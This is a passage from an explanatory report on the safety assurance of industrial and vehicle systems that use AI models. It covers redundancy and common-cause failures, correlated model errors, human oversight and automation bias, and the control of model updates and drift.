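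In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted automatic braking, but Ladkin notes that it had been disabled in favour of Uber's own system. Uber's system repeatedly changed its classification of the woman and her bicycle in the last five seconds, and braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. As far as Ladkin's account goes, false alarms were not Uber's reason for disabling Volvo's system, but doing so still left the car with no automatic braking independent of Uber's software, only a safety driver behind the wheel.

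### Putting safety inside or outside the model

Developers can also train the model to behave safely, usually by rewarding safe behaviour and penalising dangerous behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on this training to a fox guarding the henhouse. Drawing on 45 years in process automation, Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, similarly distinguishes AI safety, which mostly aims to make the model trustworthy, from process safety, which aims to keep the plant safe when the model is wrong. Koelemij would let AI optimise a process but never change trip settings, suppress a safety function or bypass a safeguard. He would also keep the protection layers deterministic and separate.

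That rule suits a plant, where danger usually shows up as a pressure, level or temperature. The US nuclear regulator similarly expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles, according to *GURU*. But the rule would be hard to apply to a car that brakes for pedestrians, because its protection system has to recognise people.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) explains why training alone can't guarantee safe behaviour in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Training examples cover only a small part of what a model may encounter, so training makes bad behaviour less likely without ruling it out. Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Robot designers often add a separate layer that blocks forbidden actions, such as touching a stove. Ramnauth and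 colleagues see a trade-off between covering many situations weakly and enforcing a few limits strongly.

This trade-off is a good reason to use both. A pressure trip does nothing about hazards that don't affect pressure, while training may discourage dangerous behaviour that nobody wrote a limit for. Koelemij describes how a manipulated model might make a series of small changes, each plausible, that together bring a plant close to danger. A trip would act only after the safety margin was gone. But Feng and colleagues point out that text-based safety training doesn't check whether an action is physically possible or safe, so an instruction with no harmful words can still lead a robot to do something dangerous. They recommend combining such training with run-time checks and hardware limits.

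In the earlier example, better training could cut demands on the shutdown from ten a year to one in ten years, which would bring the accident rate back to 0.001 a year. But a plant can't assume that improvement in advance. The shutdown's failure rate comes from tests of simple equipment, while the demand rate has to come from experience with that version of the model. Until the plant has enough of that experience, it should design the shutdown for frequent demands.

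## Using redundancy when copies share the same faults

Engineers who have neither a backup for a trained model nor known limits for it can run several models and combine their outputs by voting. Whether a second model counts as a spare depends on how often both are wrong at the same time.

### Why copies protect hardware but not software

Two identical pressure switches usually wear out at different times, so one will probably work when the other fails.

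A second computer running the same program helps if the first loses power. But software faults are systematic, and copying a program also copies its dormant faults, as *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) points out. One of its examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when the backup navigation unit ran the same software as the main one. A number too large for the memory set aside for it shut down both units, and the rocket broke up within a minute of launch.

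The same is true of copies of a trained model. Connecting them to different cameras may make them disagree occasionally, because the pictures differ slightly, but it won't remove a mistake the model has learned.

### The common-cause calculation

Suppose a shutdown system has two channels, each a complete path from sensor to valve, and either one can stop the process. Each channel fails on 1% of demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of demands.

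Engineers usually correct this figure with a beta factor. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, beta is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting several components, such as vibration, miscalibration or poor maintenance. If beta is a tenth, a common cause disables both channels on 0.1% of demands. The remaining failures coincide on about 0.008% of demands (0.9% × 0.9%). Both channels therefore fail on about 0.11% of demands, 11 times as often as the first calculation suggested. A pair that seemed on the border of SIL 3 and SIL 4 is therefore in SIL 2.

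| Beta | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

At a beta of 10%, a third channel makes almost no difference, and reducing beta would help the plant far more. IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating beta, and *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software in digital control systems. For faults in the software itself, identical copies belong in the bottom row.

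### Different programs for the same job

To reduce shared faults, engineers can have separate teams write different programs from one specification, a method called N-version programming. A voter compares the programs' answers and takes the majority. If there are only two programs and they disagree, there is no majority, but a system with a safe state can switch to it. Swedish State Railways used such a pair around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

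Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes the Gothenburg system and reports the best-known test of the idea. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

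Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Others handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder, so that people working separately make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

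The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. More experience may not have helped, though, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that it fails.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

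Paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, but AI coding agents can now produce dozens of versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 models in five agent systems. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 were run on a million further inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

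The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different agent systems. The most common mistake was in the geometry used to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

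Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

That average overstates the benefit of voting, because most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, while the other 47 averaged only about 173. Voting gave no protection when two of the three programs made the same mistake about the circle. At the 95th percentile, where only one in twenty does worse, failures barely changed, from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups.

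These results all come from one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader check, in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one solution to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have given.

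Using different models helped most. When all solutions came from one model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible gain with three versions and 24% with five. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions barely helped. No combination did better than the best single model, so a developer might get more from choosing a better model than from adding weaker ones.

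Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is bad for safety functions, which mostly have to act in unusual conditions. Tests can also make faults look more varied than they are. For one problem, 34 faulty solutions showed 16 patterns of failure, but most came from the same underlying error.

### Models that decide while the system runs

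Finished software written by an AI agent is ordinary code, so engineers can find a shared fault, correct it in every version and test the correction. A trained model that makes decisions during operation has no faulty line of code to correct, so whoever approves it depends more on evidence that other models make different mistakes.

Most of this evidence comes from language models answering test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

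Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

If models agree on a wrong answer, a voter will accept it and comparing their outputs will raise no alarm. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting could not identify which one.

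Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimated how much extra models are worth. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Ten copies of a small language model had a correlation of 0.70, so they were worth about 1.4. (The copies differed at all only because language models choose their words partly at random.) For small models from four developers, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5. The questions concerned common misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on other subjects.

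Models also share errors when estimating quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of 15 small models had an average correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less affected by extreme values. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average error, so averaging them removes the scatter but leaves the average error.

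*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. That figure is harder to interpret because if two perfect forecasters both give a 70% chance to an event that doesn't happen, their errors are identical even though neither made a mistake.

None of these tasks involves a camera or a valve, and many of the models are now old, so an assessor can't use the results to set a beta factor. It's also unclear whether better models will make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found more agreement among accurate models, but in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tasks, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models.

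### The dispute over the baseline

Some of this correlation may exist only because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models always answer easy questions correctly and get hard ones wrong half the time, independently of each other. If half the questions are hard, each model is wrong on 25% of all questions. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both will be wrong on about 6% of the questions, but the true figure is 12.5%, twice as many, because all their errors fall on the hard questions.

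In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used, this time allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. Garg worked on both papers.

The correction has its own weakness, because analysts must infer difficulty from the models' answers. If every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the questions it affects simply look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other developers. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to limit this problem by judging each pair of models against the wrong answers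 the other models give to the same question, but the result still depends on which other models are included.

The choice of baseline matters much less to someone approving a shutdown system than to a researcher asking whether AI developers are producing models that are too similar. In the example, both models are wrong on 12.5% of the questions whatever the explanation. Knight and Leveson pointed out in 1986 that, in operation, it doesn't matter why programs fail on the same input, only that they do. The explanation helps when engineers choose a remedy. If both models fail because fog hides the pedestrian, replacing one camera model with another won't help, but adding a radar might.

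### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask developers to run all the channels on the same realistic cases and count how often they fail together. Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 10,000 pedestrians and each misses 100. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian only once on average. If both miss 40 of the same pedestrians, the pair's failure rate is 0.4%, and the developers should use that figure in the assurance case instead of 0.01%. They should also break the count down by conditions such as night and rain, because an average over mostly easy cases can hide a cluster of joint failures.

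If the detectors never miss the same pedestrian in 10,000 cases, the 3/r rule supports only a claim that they do so less than 0.03% of the time. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take 30,000 cases without a joint miss, just as it would for a single detector. Redundancy shortens the testing only if the assessor has some other reason to believe the channels are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify that belief at the failure rates aviation requires. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) therefore lets developers set separate test targets for redundant channels only if they first verify independence or include the dependence in their statistics.

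Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, offer two measures for systems with several object detectors. One is based on the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and the other on the share that all of them get right. Any voting rule's result falls between the two. The first measure is the most that voting could achieve, because no rule can detect a cyclist that every detector misses.

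Systems that use different sensors and methods are more likely to fail independently than different models reading the same picture. Radar works in the dark and performs well in bad weather, while both conditions can impair cameras. At a fuel tank, a float switch would share almost none of a camera model's weaknesses. But different sensors also capture different information, as *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) explains, so one may only partly replace another. For example, radar can detect an object ahead, but it can't read a traffic light.

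Different sensors can also fail together. Werling and colleagues give the example of radar and lidar software that both struggle to separate stationary objects from the background, so both are more likely to miss the same object. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) also point to faults in calibration, software and the timing between sensors. They warn that combining sensor data can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so a car could lose its redundancy before anyone notices. Their free toolkit adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings. Developers could use it to check whether one channel still works when another degrades.

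An assessor should not count two models as independent just because they come from different vendors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring independence directly and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. Without such a measurement, the assessor should treat two models reading the same camera as one channel.

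## Giving human operators a role they can carry out

If two models reading the same camera count as one channel, a person may be a good choice for the second, because people tend to make different mistakes from models. Under HSE's figures, a plant can assume that an operator in a well-designed control room responds correctly nine times in ten. But an operator who trusts the model may repeat the model's mistakes, and one who has watched it run smoothly for months may be out of practice when it fails.

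### Bainbridge's argument

This problem is much older than trained models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at conventional automation in process plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator's two main jobs are then to watch the automation and to take over when it goes wrong.

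Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual.

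The operator needs to know what the process is doing, too. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in seconds must act with much less knowledge of it. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on staff who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

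Watching is no easier. Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm works better, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. If a plant installs a computer because it makes faster and better decisions than a person, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

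Bainbridge recommends that a process stop automatically when something fails, if stopping is simple and cheap. A person can respond if the process can safely wait several minutes. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Operators can keep up their skills by running the process by hand for part of each shift or by practising on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general strategies. Systems that rarely need a person may therefore require the most spending on training.

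### Air France 447 and the Tempe crash

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, concludes in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the speed sensors, making the speed readings inconsistent. The copilots didn't connect the loss of the readings with the procedure for it, and the pilot at the controls made inputs that destabilised the aircraft. It stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain returned after a minute and a half, but the crew never diagnosed the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

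Bainbridge had recommended that automation should fail obviously, and this one did. The autopilot disconnected, and a stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. But neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings, so fading skill alone does not explain their difficulty. If an assurance case depends on people taking over, they need to have practised that particular takeover.

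The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, described earlier, shows what can go wrong with monitoring. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings reported by Smart Cities Dive. Uber had disabled the software's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, according to *Blind Spot*, so the car began to slow gradually and alerted the operator about a second later. That left roughly 0.2 seconds, too little for anyone to respond, so in practice the only protection was an operator who was already watching the road.

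The operator was watching a video instead. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, Fortune (2019) reported, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The operator had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. That is less than Bainbridge's half-hour, so breaks every 30 minutes would not have been enough. Uber needed a way to make sure the operator was watching the road, such as a second crew member or a camera that detects when the driver looks away.

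### What professionals do with wrong advice

*Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* describes over-reliance as accepting a system's output uncritically, and under-reliance as dismissing output that is right. Over-reliance can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error.

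Most of the recent experiments involve doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. Some worked alone, while others also saw advice from GPT-4, given as a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges below cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

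| Form of the advice | Followed it when the diagnosis was right | Followed it when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two groups were 5.0 and 2.5 points more accurate than those who worked alone, but these differences could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to accept the AI's advice.

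The last column only partly supports that explanation. Radiologists rejected wrong advice far more often with step-by-step reasoning than with a list, but no more often than with a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the single diagnosis), which would have helped anyone who followed its advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three forms of advice were right or all were wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. The figures for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per group.

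*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which over-reliance was much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly with correct advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice |
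|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the radiologists had judged the mammograms independently of the AI, the two columns would be about the same, and the radiologists would have caught roughly 80% of the AI's errors. The inexperienced ones caught 20%. An engineer who multiplied the AI's error rate by the radiologists' usual error rate would therefore expect only about a quarter as many cases where both were wrong as the experiment found. The effect is probably smaller in hospitals, because the AI in the experiment was wrong far more often than real products are and no patient was at risk.

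The absence of an alert can also mislead people. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors in three cases reasoned significantly worse than those who got error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it.

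There is also evidence that people rely too little on automated systems. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Results from everyday practice can be more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. They found no detectable difference between these notes and those of physicians without the chatbot. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the comparison didn't test what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

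### Evidence on loss of skill

The clearest sign of lost skill comes from Poland, where four clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that in the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the drop.

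A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before using the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Once adjusted for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was no better or worse than their rate before. The experienced endoscopists' rate stayed at about 27% to 28% throughout.

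The trials' results may differ partly because they counted different things. Sánchez describes a trial of this kind of AI in which much of the improvement came from finding adenomas of 5 mm or less. If endoscopists come to rely on the AI mainly for those, the Norwegian count would miss most of the loss. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period.

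Neither study addresses Bainbridge's concern about people who never learned to work without automation. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence. In that study, trainees who learned with AI later performed better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but it covered only six endoscopists. It is reasonable for a plant to test for loss of skill, but the evidence doesn't show how large that loss will be.

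### What AI adds to the old problem

Unlike a conventional alarm, a language model can justify a wrong answer in fluent prose. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluency makes over-reliance worse, but found no direct test of this. In Spitzer's study, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without detailed reasoning. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

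How hard AI advice is to check may matter more than how well it reads. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a full diagnosis takes about as much work as making one. The ease of checking marked spots may explain why AI has helped with mammograms. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

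There is stronger evidence that people struggle with errors that carry no warning sign. The Air France crew at least knew that the autopilot had disconnected. When a model misreads a scan or a tank, its output usually looks the same as a correct answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark score and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

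The researchers had inserted the errors deliberately, though, so other models may have found them easy to spot. Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, so the light could be green when the advice is wrong. In a plant, a warning based on a separate sensor would be safer.

A model can also produce more decisions than anyone can review. Hundreds of US hospitals used one model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false and it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see how poor the model's overall record was. The Swedish trial shows that AI can also reduce the workload, so its effect on workload depends on the design.

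The remaining concern is that operators of AI systems have no stable rule to learn. A pilot can read in a manual when an autopilot will disconnect. An operator may discover that a camera model misreads full tanks in evening light, but the next retraining could correct that weakness and create another. The concern seems plausible, but none of these experiments followed people for long enough to see whether they learn a model's weak points. The experience that helped in Dratsch's experiment was with mammograms rather than with the AI.

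### EASA's levels of AI authority

EASA sorts AI in aviation into four levels based on how it shares work with people. This scale is separate from the levels A to D for aviation software. The examples here come from other industries and match EASA's AI levels only approximately.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Nothing while it runs | A program that sorts old maintenance records |
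| 1 | Supports a person with information, analysis or advice | Judge the output and decide | The hydrogen forecast |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Watch, override and recover | Uber's test car |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Little or nothing in real time, though someone remains responsible | A driverless taxi |

The experiments with doctors mostly test the human role at level 1, where over-reliance is the main danger. Level 2 requires the sustained attention and sudden takeovers that Bainbridge thought people do badly, so it may demand more of the operator than level 3 does. At level 3, the equipment has to keep the system safe, because the assurance case can't assume a person will catch errors in time. A developer therefore can't make a weak level 3 system acceptable just by adding someone to watch it.

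In its 2026 guidance to regulators, EASA similarly says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It recommends asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need its own formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Dratsch's results suggest applying that exemption narrowly, because a reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer may not be independent of it. The reviewer should therefore record a judgement before seeing the answer.

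### Checking that oversight is real

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a simple way to see what oversight can achieve:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × severity of the harm

Human oversight reduces the middle term in Srivastava and Sah's formula by stopping wrong outputs before they have an effect, not by making the model fail less often. Srivastava and Sah therefore recommend measuring how quickly people detect failures and whether they can override them. The formula doesn't show how well a particular operator will perform, so an approver needs evidence on several points.

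The approver should first check that the operator has time to act before harm occurs, because nothing else helps if they don't. This means adding up the time to notice the problem, understand it, decide, act and wait for the equipment to respond, then comparing the total with how long the danger takes to cause harm. If the total is too long, the system needs an automatic guard. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, warn in joint guidance that when AI directly influences industrial controls, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

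Operators also need information that doesn't come from the model. The agencies recommend training staff to check its output against other sensors, such as those for temperature or vibration, and against what they can see and hear. An explanation from the model is a weaker check. Sánchez notes that explanations added after a prediction only approximate how the model reached it, and that two explanation methods can give contradictory accounts of the same output.

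The operator must have the authority to act on that information. A stop button is little use if the operator needs a manager's permission to press it or expects a reprimand after a false alarm. The agencies want AI systems to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, so someone on every shift should be allowed to order the change.

Operators should practice without the AI as part of their normal schedule, and the plant should record the results. A gradual decline in those results would be an early sign of lost skill. Drills should include cases in which the model gives a wrong answer that looks normal, as well as cases in which it shuts down.

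The most direct evidence of whether operators can carry out their role is how often they succeed when they take over from the AI. By the 3/r rule, 30 successful takeovers in a row during drills would show with 95% confidence that operators fail less than one time in ten. The drills should be unannounced and spread over all the shifts, because 30 successes by the best operator are weak evidence of how a new recruit would do on a night shift. A plant should also count needless takeovers.

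### Comparing alerts with the staff available

Workload is the easiest of these points to calculate. Suppose a camera model monitors a group of fuel tanks and alerts an operator 15 minutes before a tank would overflow. The operator needs five minutes to compare the picture with the gauge and decide whether to close the inlet valve. The valve takes two minutes to close, so the operator has to start the check within eight minutes of the alert.

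If alerts arrive at random and one operator with no other duties handles them in order, standard queueing formulas give these results:

| Alerts per hour | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before a check starts | Checks that start too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.8 minutes | 1% |
| 6 | 50% | 2.5 minutes | 9% |
| 9 | 75% | 7.5 minutes | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 27.5 minutes | 72% |

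At 12 alerts an hour, the operator would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing. Even at six alerts an hour, when the operator is free half the time, 9% of checks start too late. If the operator also makes the wrong decision in one of every ten checks that start on time, about 18% of overflows get past this layer of protection, nearly twice HSE's typical figure. Real alerts may also come in clusters, for example when fog affects every camera at once, which would make the delays longer.

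If 88% of the alerts are false, as with the sepsis model, about eight of the nine alerts an hour would be false, and the operator can't tell which until the checks are done. Cutting those eight to two would reduce the share of late checks from 35% to about 1%. The plant could do this by making the model less sensitive, but the model might then miss real overflows. A second operator would also help, although staffing one extra post around the clock takes about five people.

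Closing a tank's inlet valve is safe, so the plant could also have the system close it automatically if nobody has cleared the alert within 13 minutes. A late check would then interrupt a delivery instead of causing a spill. But at nine alerts an hour, the system could needlessly stop deliveries several times an hour, so the plant would still have to reduce false alerts first.

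## Controlling updates and failures that reach every copy at once

Retraining a model can change its false-alarm rate overnight, which affects whether an operator can keep up with its alerts. It can also change every other test result in the assurance case. An approver therefore has to decide in advance how the model is allowed to change and how to limit the damage if a bad change reaches many sites at once.

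### Change control in earlier automation

Once an assessor has approved earlier automation, its owner freezes the design and reviews each proposed change before making it. Suppose a depot wants its program to close a tank's inlet valve when the tank is 92% full instead of 90%. An engineer works out what else this would affect. The valve would have less time to close before the tank overflows, and an alarm set at 91% to warn that the valve has failed to close would sound during every normal filling. The team moves the alarm and retests both functions. After a manager approves the change, the depot updates its drawings and operating instructions, then installs the new program and keeps a copy of the old one.

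This is slow, but the work is limited because engineers can search a written program for everything that uses the 90% limit and leave the rest alone. Retraining can change any part of a model's behaviour, so under a strict reading of the old rule, the assessor would have to repeat the whole verification each time. A plant could manage that once a year but not once a week, and a model with a known fault would stay in service during the verification.

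A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, so the supplier can retrain it, alter the filters around it or withdraw it without the plant doing anything. A plant can ask for a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of withdrawal and allows time to test the replacement. It can also send the model the same few hundred test cases every day and compare the answers, which would expose many unannounced changes. If the supplier won't fix the version, the assessor's evidence may describe a version that is no longer running. It would then be safer to keep the model at level D, where it can't affect a safety function.

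### Drift

A frozen model can also lose accuracy when its inputs change, which is called drift. If the depot repaints its tanks, installs brighter lamps or lets the camera lens get scratched, the pictures no longer look like the training data. Drift doesn't trigger change control, because nobody has proposed a change to the model.

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare the model's answers with the truth, but this can be slow. Suppose a depot's camera model misses 1% of full tanks, and a scratched lens raises this to 2%. To tell the two rates apart reliably, the depot needs about 1,600 fillings in which something other than the model, such as a float switch, confirms that the tank was full. At ten fillings a day, that takes more than five months.

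An alarm on the inputs can react within hours because it only has to detect that the pictures have become brighter or blurrier. But brighter pictures may be harmless, and a badly placed scratch may cause errors while hardly changing the average brightness. In the runway experiment described earlier, rejecting pictures with unusual properties caught barely more errors than rejecting pictures at random. A depot could inspect the camera when an input alarm goes off, and rely on the float switch to measure accuracy.

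### Changes approved in advance

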